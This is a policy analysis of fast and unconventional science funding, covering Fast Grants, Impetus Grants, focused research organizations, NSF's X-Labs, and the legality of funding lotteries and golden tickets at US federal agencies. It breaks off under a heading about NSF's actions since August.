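Applicants had to run their own lab or research program and already be working on Covid-19. Their project also had to be able to help within six months, according to *Fast Grants* (2020), a University of Utah Health notice to its researchers. Awards ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. The founders expected at most a few hundred applications but received 4,000 serious ones in the first week and more than 6,000 in all.

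Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, graded the applications. At least three of them read each winning application, but they didn't have to agree. Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the program. That is 400 to 800 hours for 6,000 applications, or 4 to 8 minutes each, whereas a single NSF review takes nearly four hours. Applicants spent about 3,000 hours on the forms, or roughly 12 hours per award, compared with about 620 at NSF. Part of that gap comes from the eligibility rule, because people already working on a project have done much of the planning.

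The first decisions took 48 hours, though some early applicants waited longer, and later rounds took up to two weeks. A Toronto pediatrician applied on April 6, got approval on April 16 and had the money on April 20 (Borthwick 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). That is still far faster than the 200 to 600 days that the founders cite for a decision at NIH. A little over two weeks after the founders had the idea, Fast Grants had made more than 100 grants worth over $18 million, according to Cowen's blog post *Fast Grants update* (Marginal Revolution, 2020). In total, it gave more than $50 million to over 260 projects, an average of about $190,000, and funded about 4 percent of applications.

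### Where the speed came from

The short form and the small group of reviewers saved time. Skipping the panel meeting probably mattered less, because some public funders kept their panels and were also quick. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes a British government call whose panels met every week and aimed to decide within 10 days of submission. From the end of March to the end of June 2020, the call received about 650 applications and made 52 awards worth about £46 million in total, so the average award was several times larger than a Fast Grant. The pace strained the staff considerably. During the SARS outbreak, Canada's health research agency approved four of 18 proposals within 10 days of submission, according to *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research*.

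Agencies can also save time by skipping outside review. NSF may do this for two kinds of small award, RAPID and EAGER, which usually reach researchers in less than a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for a typical federal grant. According to the Institute for Progress's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million in 2020, almost all of them through RAPID and EAGER. Congress requires NIH to get outside review for most of its decisions. Even so, an NIH program that helped companies produce more Covid tests used outside reviewers and took an average of 35 days to fund successful applicants. It depended on industry professionals who reviewed for 40 hours a week with little or no pay.

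These cases suggest that much of the usual nine months is waiting time. At NSF's pace, a proposal with three reviews gets about 12 hours of reading. A funder can shorten the wait without shortening the reading, for example by handling applications as they arrive instead of in annual batches. The Dam Foundation, a Norwegian health funder, cut its average waiting time by more than 60 percent this way, according to a talk in RoRI's series for funders. But a funder that does this has to accept or reject each proposal before seeing later ones.

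Private funding also made it easier to move quickly. Several donors gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the founders, and no law dictated how proposals had to be reviewed. Grantees could redirect the money to any Covid-19 research and had to send only a one-paragraph update each month, so their universities had few terms to negotiate. A university could still delay payment, which the call promised "as quickly as your university can receive it," according to Florida State University's *Research Resources Related to COVID-19* (2020).

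The founders had less success with clinical trials. They funded a number of US drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar offices were slow to approve them. Fast funding doesn't shorten these reviews, which take much longer in ordinary times. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* found that the median time from a complete submission to the committee's judgment was 10.5 days for Covid-19 studies and 98 days for regular ones.

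### What the grants achieved

When the founders surveyed their grantees, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant sped it up by a few months. The founders think it quite possible that most of the 64 percent would have found the money eventually. Their best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner, though they say they will never know what would have happened without the grants.

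The founders of Fast Grants could have learned more about the effect of their grants by surveying rejected applicants to see how many did the work anyway. They rejected more than 5,700 applications, many of them presumably close to being funded. Winners surveyed by their own funder have a reason to say that the grant was essential, and the founders don't report how many winners replied.

The founders also counted about 356 papers that credited Fast Grants by 2021, including several highly cited ones. But a lab usually thanks all its funders, so a credit doesn't show how much the grant contributed. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Fast Grants. By contrast, the UK's main research funder published an impact evaluation of its own Covid-19 funding (UKRI, 2023). Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science says in an article on Fast Grants and similar ventures that efforts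 to improve science have mostly lacked good evidence on whether they worked (Stiffman, 2023).

#### SalivaDirect

The founders' best-known success is SalivaDirect, a saliva test for Covid-19 from Yale. They say Yale's own school of public health couldn't fund it in time. US regulators authorized it in August 2020, and by January 2022 more than 160 labs offered it, according to MacMillan (2020), in *Saliva-Based COVID-19 Testing Set to Expand*. But Labcompare's *FDA Issues EUA to Yale-developed, NBA-funded Saliva COVID-19 Test* (2020) reports that the National Basketball Association also helped pay for it. Four other saliva tests already had authorization, according to The Scientist's *FDA Approves New Saliva-Based COVID-19 Test*. Fast Grants probably helped make a cheap test available sooner, but saliva testing would have existed without it.

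#### Fluvoxamine

The program's largest grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University, who co-leads the TOGETHER trial of Covid-19 treatments, which started in Brazil. The trial's most promising result was for fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant. According to *Fluvoxamine for the Early Treatment of COVID-19*, 79 of 741 patients on the drug and 119 of 756 on a placebo went to a hospital or spent more than six hours in an emergency unit, a 32 percent lower risk with the drug. For hospital admission alone, the reduction was 21 percent, with a confidence interval from a 41 percent reduction to a 5 percent increase.

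In May 2022 US regulators declined to authorize fluvoxamine for Covid-19 because the data were insufficient (Leo and Erman 2022, *FDA declines to authorize common antidepressant as COVID treatment*). A later trial, COVID-OUT, found no benefit (Offord, *What's the Evidence for Fluvoxamine in COVID-19*). Pooled analyses of the trials disagree. *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration* found no significant benefit, while *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19* found one, especially at 200 mg a day or more. It isn't clear that Fast Grants helped find a treatment, but the trial it funded may still have been a good use of the money. Doctors needed to know whether cheap existing drugs worked, and the trial had tested 11 treatments by January 2022.

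#### Established scientists and obvious targets

The reviewers gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution, but a large share of the grants went to the top 20 universities. Mills told Borthwick that the program chose people with a record of high productivity. Reviewers had only minutes for each application, so they probably relied heavily on applicants' past work. The grantees' well-cited papers are therefore weak evidence of the grants' effect. The founders reply that many grantees had little or no other funding when they applied, which is a good reason to fund them but doesn't show what the money added. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks nonprofits, cites 2020 press reports in which several scientists doubted that such hasty review could lead to well-constructed studies.

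The pandemic also made it easier to choose projects. Everyone could see the need for tests, virus sequencing and trials of existing drugs, and the founders say they picked "the most obvious bets." A reviewer may need only a few minutes to recognize a useful Covid test. In ordinary research, the reviewer also has to work out whether the question matters, and a speculative proposal may need a long explanation.

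### Successors

By January 2022, Fast Grants had spent all its money, and Collison, Hsu and others had started the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organization in California for which donors pledged $650 million. Arc gives scientists renewable eight-year terms and lets them change direction, so it keeps the flexibility of Fast Grants but not the small awards or quick decisions. This design may reflect the founders' survey, in which 78 percent of their grantees said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely.

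Impetus Grants, which funds research on aging, copies Fast Grants much more closely. Martin Borch Jensen, a biologist who co-founded Gordian Biotechnology, started it in 2021 after hearing Collison describe Fast Grants. First-round applications were less than a page long, and most decisions came in under three weeks, according to Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1*. Awards go up to $500,000.

Borch Jensen made two changes that bear on the criticisms of Fast Grants. Reviewers didn't know who had proposed an idea when they judged how much it would matter if true, and applicants didn't have to run a lab. In Federation of American Scientists' *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, he says that almost a quarter of the awards went to graduate students and postdocs. He also arranged for a journal to publish the projects' negative results. He expects Impetus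 to produce more breakthroughs, and possibly more failures, than a traditional funder would with the same money, but he too admits that there is no comparison group.

Impetus has stayed fast outside an emergency, but its later rounds have been much smaller. The first competition made 98 grants from $26 million. The second, in 2022, made 14 grants worth $4 million, according to Impetus Grants' *Round 2 Results and collaboration with Hevolution*. By January 2026 the program's total had reached $34 million and its third round had closed, which leaves about $4 million for that round. VitaDAO's *Longevity Newsletter* reported that in April 2026 Impetus was preparing a fourth round focused on shared datasets for AI in biology. An unofficial copy of the Impetus Grants website gives a target of at least $5 million for an open round and lists more than 200 papers and preprints from the program.

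Public agencies may find the model harder to adopt. Cowen told Borthwick that several governments and many foundations wanted to learn from Fast Grants but had layers of bureaucracy that are hard to remove. Mills doubted that large agencies could copy it without leaders who want to disrupt the system.

### When speed is worth an error

Suppose a funder has money for 100 projects. Careful review picks 60 that succeed, while quick review picks 50 but decides nine months sooner. If failed projects are worth nothing, quick review produces a sixth less value, before counting the time saved. It is still the better choice if a nine-month delay would reduce the value of the results by more than a sixth.

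| Loss of value from delay | Value left after nine months | Successes quick review needs to match careful review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 96% | 58 |
| 2% a month | 83% | 50 |
| Half every year | 59% | 36 |
| Half every six months | 35% | 21 |

If quick review picks 50 successes per 100 grants and slower review picks 60, the two do equally well when results lose about 2 percent of their value each month. A Covid-19 treatment was losing value much faster in 2020, since a trial delayed nine months from April would have started after the first vaccinations. If the value halved every six months, quick review could pick only 21 successes and do about as well. A loss of 5 percent a year is more realistic for basic research that will be useful for decades, and at that rate quick review can have only two more failures per 100 grants and still match slower review.

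Nobody has measured how many more failures quick review causes, so the ten in this example are a guess. Even careful panels can't make fine distinctions among good proposals, which suggests that a funder loses little by skipping the last round of discussion. But a reviewer with a few minutes may miss a flaw that a panel would catch. Accuracy also matters more when few applicants win, because a funder that supports 4 percent of proposals must identify the very best, while one that supports half only has to avoid the worst.

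The Institute for Progress argues that in a crisis the biggest successes matter more than the average project, so a funder should worry less about weak ones. But if the money runs out, funding a weak project also means rejecting another that might have been a big success. Fast Grants' founders were more afraid of missing important work than of looking silly, but they made 260 grants from 6,000 applications, so they needed good judgment to avoid both.

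Fast Grants also save applicants time, taking 12 hours per award instead of 620. At $50 an hour, the saving is worth about $30,000, or 16 percent of the average Fast Grant, which is nearly as much as the sixth of the value lost in the example. But this saving comes from the short form, which a funder can also combine with careful review.

A funder can also lose less money on quick decisions that turn out wrong by starting with a small award and reviewing carefully before making a larger one. Some Fast Grants worked this way, though nobody had planned it. The Toronto pediatrician later won money for his study from Canada's health research agency, as did an Ottawa cancer researcher who had used a Fast Grant to gather early data on a Covid-19 vaccine. For this to work as a policy, the first award has to support the team until the second arrives, which takes most of a year at NIH's usual pace.

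## Focused research organizations: funding a time-limited team instead of a project

Some research tools take a team of engineers several years to build, and a small grant can't pay for them even if it arrives quickly. Focused research organizations (FROs) exist for this kind of work. Each employs its own full-time team and closes or turns into something else when its fixed term ends.

The idea grew out of talks among scientists who were trying to map the brain, most of them in Ed Boyden's lab at MIT, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Two people in those talks, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), proposed it to the next US administration in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*. They later wrote *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues) with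 Tom Kalil, a former US deputy director for technology and innovation.

### Which problems suit an FRO

Rodriques and Marblestone argue that universities and companies both leave a gap. Academic careers reward individual credit, which discourages large coordinated teams. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to make things that everyone can use. The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* (2022) describes projects in this gap as too big for one academic lab, too complex for a loose group of labs, and not profitable enough for a startup or a company's research department. They are also too small for a national program like the Human Genome Project.

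The 2020 memo proposed 16 FROs for about $1 billion. Each would receive $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. Each would also have a chief executive, its own full-time staff, measurable goals and an end date set at the start. The government would renew an FRO only in exceptional cases, because Rodriques and Marblestone wanted to prevent the organizations from aging and drifting from their purpose.

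An FRO changes who receives research money and in what form, but someone must still choose which organization to fund. If a funder used consensus panel review, a cautious panel would presumably pick cautious FROs. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested having a program manager choose instead of a committee of peer reviewers, and wanted someone willing to back projects even when experts dispute their feasibility. As with a golden ticket, one person could decide to fund a project, but the decision would commit $50 million.

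### Convergent Research

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs, in 2021. It was the first initiative in a network set up by the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures. For its first FROs, Convergent looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time employees, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) reports that it had launched almost a dozen organizations by the fall of 2025.

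Convergent has to seek out proposals because researchers rarely plan an organization that nobody has offered to fund. It hires fellows, supports workshops and asks scientists which missing tools hold their fields back. It then drops the projects that a university, company or government lab could do. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that 100 to 200 missing tools and datasets would each suit an FRO.

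Convergent also ran an open call with the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. They reviewed nearly 100 applications and gave five teams a six-month residency to develop their plans. About 5 percent of applicants were selected, close to the success rate at Fast Grants. Marblestone and Gamick expected at least one FRO to result, so perhaps 1 percent of applicants will get an organization.

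After an FRO launches, Convergent sits on its board, deals with funders and helps with hiring. It can also press for a change of strategy or executives. Marblestone and Gamick know of no other organization dedicated to creating FROs and would like to see more. Until others exist, any blind spot in Convergent's judgment affects nearly the whole field. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* carries a November 2026 announcement that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on December 1 and become an adviser.

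### Three examples

E11 Bio is building an imaging system to map the wiring of brains. It aims to make these maps a hundred times cheaper, which would allow studies that nobody can afford now. Marblestone and Gamick report this goal but no cost reduction so far.

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute works on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. It has described methods that let a lab analyze nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. This is the clearest technical result among Convergent's FROs, though it will matter only if other labs adopt the methods.

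The Lean FRO develops Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Many mathematicians have adopted it, and it has become important for AI systems that prove theorems, because the checker catches their mistakes. Lean already existed when Convergent identified it as a promising platform, so the FRO isn't responsible for all of its spread.

Lean also bears on AI safety, because a program is a mathematical object that people can prove things about, for example that it never reveals a password. Such proofs take a lot of skilled work, and Marblestone and Gamick hope that AI help with them could make software more secure. But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and it is much harder to define good behavior for an AI system than to define keeping a password secret.

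Marblestone and Gamick give a budget and staff range for Convergent's early FROs as a group but no figures for each one, so an outsider can't work out what the thirtyfold gain in proteomics cost.

Two other Convergent efforts are closer to AI safety. One of the five teams in the ARIA residency was working on ways to govern AI through computer hardware, and Convergent is looking into FROs for controlling AI systems.

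### Tech Labs and X-Labs

Britain has funded an FRO outside Convergent's portfolio. After a competition, the government's Research Ventures Catalyst program gave initial support to Bind Research, which studies how small molecules interact with proteins that have no fixed shape. Such proteins are hard to target with drugs.

The American version is much larger. In December 2025 NSF announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund independent research teams outside traditional academic institutions. NSF planned to spend up to $1 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork*. In May 2026 NSF relaunched the program as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

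The name matches that of an earlier proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress. In rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, he called for at least 20 labs across several agencies, each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Some would be modeled on FROs, and others would do open-ended basic science or pass money on to smaller projects.

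NSF's 2026 solicitation divides the funding into phases. A team first gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of preparation. NSF then decides which teams advance to a second phase of two to three years, with up to $50 million a year. The best can continue for a further period of no fixed length. At $10 million to $50 million a year per lab, the range NSF has given, $150 million a year would support between 3 and 15 labs at a time.

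Teams first submit a proposal of at most eight pages. NSF gives about equal weight to the team and its goal, and invites the strongest applicants to present. Outside experts and federal employees then write individual reviews, an NSF team ranks the applicants, and a contracting official makes the final selection, considering the balance of the group. The outside reviewers don't have to agree, but NSF still ranks applicants on expert opinion, and the solicitation includes no way for one reviewer to save a proposal that the others dislike.

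The solicitation originally included a test of independence. A lab must control its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and it can't share a board with a parent institution. A university can host a team during the preparation phase, but an ordinary university center would fail the test. NSF later softened the wording and called it an assessment, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. In the summer, NSF had still not written the criteria for choosing which teams would advance to the large awards.

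In May, NSF invited proposals on scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September it added three topics, in biology, computing and AI for physical systems, which it said would be the last for 2026. The first teams were due to start in December, but NSF's page on the initiative listed no awards as of early December.

| | Money per organization | Duration | Who chooses | What happens at the end |
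|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriques and Marblestone | $25–75 million in total | 5–7 years | A program manager | Closes, with rare exceptions |
| Convergent Research | $20–50 million in total | 3–7 years | Convergent and its funders | Results move to a foundation, public body or company |
| Watney's plan | $10–50 million a year | 7 years | Expert reviewers at each agency | At most 70 percent get a second term |
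| NSF X-Labs | Up to $1.5 million, then up to $50 million a year | 9–12 months, then 2–3 years, then variable | NSF staff, advised by outside experts | Renewal, outside money or a new form |

X-Labs differ somewhat from FROs in their goals. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted FROs to produce public goods, including datasets, that companies had no reason to make. NSF wants X-Labs to go beyond papers and datasets and to end with technology that private investors will pay to expand. It does require teams to plan for wide access to their inventions, but an FRO created only to release a free dataset would fit the program poorly.

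### One large award or many small ones

A $50 million FRO costs about as much as the whole Fast Grants program, which supported more than 260 projects. If the FRO fails, the money may produce very little, whereas some of 260 small projects will almost certainly work. But the two aren't direct substitutes, because 260 small projects can't produce a tool that needs 30 people working together for five years.

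Whether the tool is worth its cost depends on how much research it makes cheaper. If a $50 million FRO cuts the cost of experiments in its field by 10 percent, it pays for itself once the field has done research that would have cost $500 million at the old prices. If only one FRO in five succeeds, each success must also cover the cost of four failures, and the figure rises to $2.5 billion. With a hundredfold cost reduction, which E11 Bio is aiming for, the figure would be only about $250 million at the same success rate.

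A funder also needs to support enough FROs that at least one is likely to succeed. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of success, 16 FROs would all fail about 3 percent of the time, but three would all fail about half the time. If NSF gives its labs the maximum award, its budget supports only about three at once.

The sharpest criticism of X-Labs concerns where its money comes from. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (Van Deelen, 2026) describes a June memo that cut one unit's annual budget by 30 percent, and reports comparable cuts in many other units. Unnamed sources told Science magazine they suspected NSF was freeing up money for X-Labs, which the agency's 2026 budget had not included. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* because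 he thinks the administration is cutting basic research to pay for an experiment. Physics World notes that critics don't object to the concept itself.

NSF's overall figures partly support this suspicion. The agency's research budget was the same in 2026 as in 2024, according to an analysis by a science policy commentator (Widder 2026, in *IMHO*). Over those two years, its technology directorate, which runs X-Labs, gained $283 million, while the six traditional research directorates lost $860 million. Even if the whole gain went to X-Labs, it would explain only a third of the losses, unless other parts of NSF also fund X-Labs. In a July hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked about reports that nearly $1 billion of NSF's money was going to a $1.5 billion project, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said he didn't know the details (FedScoop, *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House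 influence over NSF grants decisions*). In August, NSF invited proposals for $1.5 billion of foundational research, but that money depends on what Congress provides (FedScoop, *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

### Milestones

Milestones let a funder check on a team without reviewing every decision, but they work better for engineering than for open questions. Convergent at first set specific, numerical targets like those the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency writes into its contracts, but Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could predict the right targets years ahead. Convergent now advises FROs to keep one fixed overall aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year and set points at which to consider giving up. This is more realistic, but makes it harder for a funder to tell a sensible change of plan from a failure.

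X-Labs milestones matter more because NSF pays only when a team completes them. The regular payments for progress reports won't cover all the salaries at a larger lab, and the rest of the money depends mostly on meeting measurable technical goals. A team that misses an important goal could have to lay people off just when it needs to try another approach. NSF says it wants risky milestones, expects good teams to miss some and will renegotiate them, but a director with salaries to pay still has a reason to promise only what the team is sure to deliver. Reinhardt (2022) similarly complains in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* that federal grants tie money to milestones and so fail to encourage high-risk research.

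An early test of the premise would help more with speculative proposals. Suppose a $50 million FRO rests on an idea with a one-in-five chance of being right, and an experiment using the first $5 million would settle the question. Funding five such FROs in full would cost $250 million and produce one success on average. Testing all five first and continuing only with the one that passes would cost $70 million. Convergent wants funding arrangements that would allow this. The preparation phase of X-Labs is structured similarly, but NSF mostly requires plans for governance, security, intellectual property and budgets in that phase. Teams with a doubtful premise should add technical milestones, which NSF allows.

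### After the end date

An end date stops an organization from outliving its purpose, but it can also break up a team that works well. Marblestone and Gamick ask each FRO to plan from the start whether its results will go to a permanent foundation, the government or a company. The choice is especially hard for widely used software like Lean, because it needs maintenance for as long as people rely on it, and the FRO's own staff know it best.

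Critics expected that scientists wouldn't give up secure academic careers for a temporary job. Marblestone and Gamick say this hasn't been a serious obstacle, since they have recruited senior professors and industry researchers, though large technology companies outbid them for some positions. These hires show that people will join an FRO but not how they fare afterward, and the first FROs were only starting to close or change form in late 2025.

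Government versions have less strict end dates. Watney would allow up to 70 percent of labs a second seven-year term, and NSF can extend successful labs more than once. Renewals would keep good teams together, but they would leave the funder with less money for new teams, and it might end up supporting another set of permanent institutes.

### Evidence of results

Most public information about how FROs perform comes from the people who launch them. There is no comparison group, and with about a dozen organizations in different fields, there may never be a good one. A lottery among finalists wouldn't help much, since even the Explorer Grant study was too small to detect a moderate effect.

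FROs do have one advantage over ordinary grants here, because they name a measurable goal in advance. In a few years anyone will be able to check whether E11 Bio made brain maps a hundred times cheaper. That would show whether the organization did what it promised, though not whether a university or company would have done it anyway. Convergent and NSF could learn something about that by following the teams they turn down at a late stage, such as the ARIA teams that don't become FROs and the X-Labs teams that don't advance beyond preparation. If several of them build their tools with other money, the case for a special kind of organization is weaker than its founders believe.

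## Whether US federal agencies may use lotteries and golden tickets

The Volkswagen and Villum foundations could adopt a lottery or a golden ticket on their own authority. A US agency spends money appropriated by Congress and must follow the statutes, regulations and presidential orders that apply to it. A program officer who wants to try either method needs to know whether the law, the White House and the agency's own policy allow it, and whether officials could defend it to rejected applicants and to Congress.

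No federal statute bans research lotteries or golden tickets by name, and no court appears to have ruled on either. Any answer is therefore an inference from the legal texts, which an agency's lawyers might read more cautiously than this report does.

### What the law allows

The table gives the most likely answer for each mechanism under four sets of rules.

| Rules | Threshold lottery | Tie-break lottery | Golden ticket |
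|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's statutes | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Merit-review rule for all agencies | Doubtful if the pool is wide | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if the funding call describes it |
| NIH's peer-review statutes | Uncertain | Probably allowed | Only for proposals that a majority recommended |
| Ban on arbitrary action | Probably allowed if the agency explains why it draws | Probably allowed on the same condition | Probably allowed if the reviewer gives written reasons |

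#### NSF's statutes

The National Science Foundation Act of 1950 gives NSF broad authority to make research grants and largely leaves the agency to decide how to select them. The American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, which became law in 2017, requires NSF to keep evaluating proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts. Neither law requires NSF to fund proposals in order of score, and program officers already depart from that order.

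Both kinds of lottery would meet the 2017 requirement, because reviewers apply the two criteria before the draw. A golden ticket would also meet it, as long as the reviewer backs the proposal on those criteria. A pure lottery would not meet it. Lottery-first selection is harder to judge, since nobody evaluates the ideas of applicants who lose the first draw, but NSF could argue that the requirement doesn't apply at that stage because a one-page outline isn't yet a proposal.

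The 1950 act, as amended, also directs NSF to avoid concentrating research too heavily in a few places. A program officer can balance awards when choosing them, but a lottery could by chance send most of the money to two or three universities. NSF could prevent this by holding separate lotteries for different groups of applicants or by capping the number of winners per institution.

A trial would have the firmest legal footing in NSF's technology directorate. NSF (2025) wrote in its year-end letter that Congress had charged the directorate to "rigorously experiment in the proposal and award process" as part of its new initiatives. The quoted wording is NSF's paraphrase of the mandate, which covers only that directorate. Permission to experiment with the process also doesn't clearly suspend the two merit criteria.

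#### The merit-review rule

A government-wide regulation, 2 CFR 200.205, requires agencies that award competitive grants to evaluate applications through an objective process, against written standards, and to describe that process in the funding call. The process must aim to select the recipients "most likely to be successful in delivering results."

That phrase supports the best legal argument against a threshold lottery. In the Swiss example, a threshold lottery sometimes rejected A, the best proposal, and funded D, which had a clearly lower score. A rejected applicant in A's position could argue that an agency that knowingly does this isn't trying to pick the proposals most likely to succeed. The agency could reply that its scores barely predict results within the pool. It would have data to support this for a narrow group of strong proposals, but much less for a pool as wide as the first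 "Experiment!" draw.

A tie-break lottery is easier to defend because the agency follows its ranking wherever reviewers can tell proposals apart. A rejected applicant could cite Goldberg and colleagues' proof against drawing lots, but the rule requires a process with the right objective, and the expected loss in the Swiss example was very small.

To use a golden ticket, an agency has to believe that a proposal most reviewers dislike is still likely to meet the program's goals. This is easy to argue if the funding call is for tests of unconventional ideas. If it is for ordinary research, a displaced applicant could cite Wang's finding that a lone supporter's enthusiasm predicted nothing beyond the average score. The call also has to describe the ticket or lottery in advance, so an agency can't add one after it has seen the applications.

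The regulation covers grants and cooperative agreements. In *Science*, his July report to the president, White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) points out that NIH and NSF can also use other transactions, a flexible kind of agreement, to bypass the usual constraints on grants. Using them might exempt a trial from the merit-review rule, but an agency that did so mainly to avoid merit review would have trouble justifying the choice.

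#### NIH's peer-review statutes

NIH has the strictest requirements. Its main peer review statute, 42 U.S.C. 289a, requires "appropriate technical and scientific peer review" of grant applications, consistent as far as practical with the system NIH was using in November 1985. A companion section, added in 1993, forbids NIH to fund a proposal that needs this review unless a majority of the reviewing group has recommended it. For grants with more than $50,000 in direct costs, the institute's advisory council must recommend the proposal too. Since 2016, institute directors have had to make the final decision on ordinary research project grants themselves.

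The majority requirement rules out the strongest form of golden ticket. A single reviewer could not secure funding for the divisive proposal in the earlier example, which would presumably lose a majority vote. A ticket could probably still help a proposal that a majority recommended but whose average score fell below the funding line, like the one in the first made-up case that three of five reviewers rated best.

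The exact position of this limit is unclear because NIH's reviewers now score applications instead of voting to approve them, and the statute doesn't define which scores amount to a recommendation. Kratsios suggests an experiment in which NIH randomly chooses which panels use golden tickets. Under the majority requirement, those tickets could lift only proposals that most of the panel already thought worth funding.

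The 1985 benchmark is more compatible with lotteries than it might seem, because NIH's review groups at that time first voted on whether to approve an application and then scored the ones they had approved. A tie-break lottery would keep both steps, while a threshold lottery would keep the vote but replace the scores with a draw. NIH would have to argue that the words "to the extent practical" allow this larger departure. Under either lottery, the institute's director would have to adopt the result of the draw as their own decision.

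#### The ban on arbitrary action

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." Courts mostly ask whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation for its decision, so a random draw isn't necessarily arbitrary in the legal sense. An agency can give such an explanation by recording who entered the draw, publishing the odds and explaining why it doesn't trust its ranking of those proposals. For a golden ticket, the explanation has to come from the reviewer, so requiring a written justification, as the Villum Foundation does, would also help the agency defend the award in court.

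Federal agencies already draw lots in other areas. Contracting rules have long required officers to settle tied low bids by lot, in front of at least three witnesses. When employers filed more petitions for skilled-worker visas in the first few days than the annual cap allowed, the immigration service chose among them at random, and a federal judge in Oregon upheld the practice in 2017. The statute required the agency to take petitions in the order they arrived, so the ruling supports a draw among petitions that arrived together. Both examples are closer to a tie-break lottery than to a threshold lottery.

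The Federal Communications Commission had to compare competing license applicants in hearings before Congress explicitly authorized it in 1981 to award licenses by lottery. The commission later used lotteries for mobile phone service. This less encouraging precedent suggests that an agency with a legal duty to compare applicants needs permission from Congress to stop. NSF's founding act imposes no such duty, but the merit-review rule comes closer to imposing one.

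A lawsuit over a single award would probably fail, because courts are reluctant to second-guess scientific judgments. The greater legal risk is that an agency's own lawyers will advise against trying lotteries or golden tickets because their use has not been tested in court.

### What the White House and the agencies allow

#### The 2025 order and the 2026 proposal

President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requires each agency head to designate a senior political appointee to review funding calls and discretionary grants. These appointees must check that grants fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. They must use their independent judgment and may not "ministerially ratify or routinely defer to" others' recommendations. Agencies can still use peer review, but only as advice.

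Selection methods with automatic results don't fit this order well. An appointee who signs whatever the draw produces is arguably ratifying it, although a draw isn't quite a recommendation. A golden ticket that guaranteed a grant would have the same problem, but one that counted only as strong advice, as at the Villum Foundation, would not. An agency could try to reconcile a lottery with the order by having the appointee review every proposal in the pool before the draw. The order also favors a broad range of recipients over "a select group of repeat players," and a draw would probably serve that goal better than a ranking.

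In the same order, Trump directed the White House budget office to revise the government-wide grant rules, and the office's 2026 proposal would write the appointees' approval power into them. If the proposal takes effect, that power will be harder to undo, because changing a regulation takes a longer process than revoking an executive order. NSF dropped the matching language from its own draft guide in October, but the order remains in effect.

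#### The July 2026 report and memorandum

The same administration is promoting golden tickets. In his July report, Kratsios argues that panels too often fund "the least divisive ideas rather than the most promising." He recommends golden tickets and writes that Denmark's Villum Experiment helps rescue high-risk breakthroughs and tends to attract better reviewers. The published evidence doesn't establish the first claim, and he gives no figures for the second. He also writes that Fast Grants made decisions in 48 hours without any significant sacrifice of scientific quality, but nobody has measured the effect on quality.

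Kratsios recommends mechanisms including fast grants, prizes and regranting, in which an agency gives scientists money to pass on to other researchers. He doesn't recommend lotteries, and he mentions partial randomization only as one of the subjects that Britain's Metascience Unit reported on in its first year.

In the accompanying budget memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) are more careful and ask agencies to study, pilot and evaluate new funding mechanisms with the White House science and budget offices. One possibility is a golden ticket that would let individual agency technical reviewers "recommend unconventional proposals" that a panel might not pass. This ticket is compatible with the 2025 order because it produces a recommendation, not an award. It could probably satisfy NIH's statutes too, if a majority of the review group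 also recommended the proposal.

The memorandum requires new mechanisms to adhere strictly to agencies' legal authorities and conflict-of-interest policies. Its examples include quadratic funding, which is in some ways more adventurous than a lottery because it gives more matching money to projects with many small backers than to projects with a few large ones. Lotteries aren't among the examples, but agencies may propose designs that aren't listed, so the memorandum doesn't encourage lotteries but doesn't ban them either.

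Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days, until October 19, to send the White House a plan with specific actions, deadlines and responsible offices. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish these plans, so the public may not learn what an agency proposed until it announces a trial.

#### What NSF has done since August

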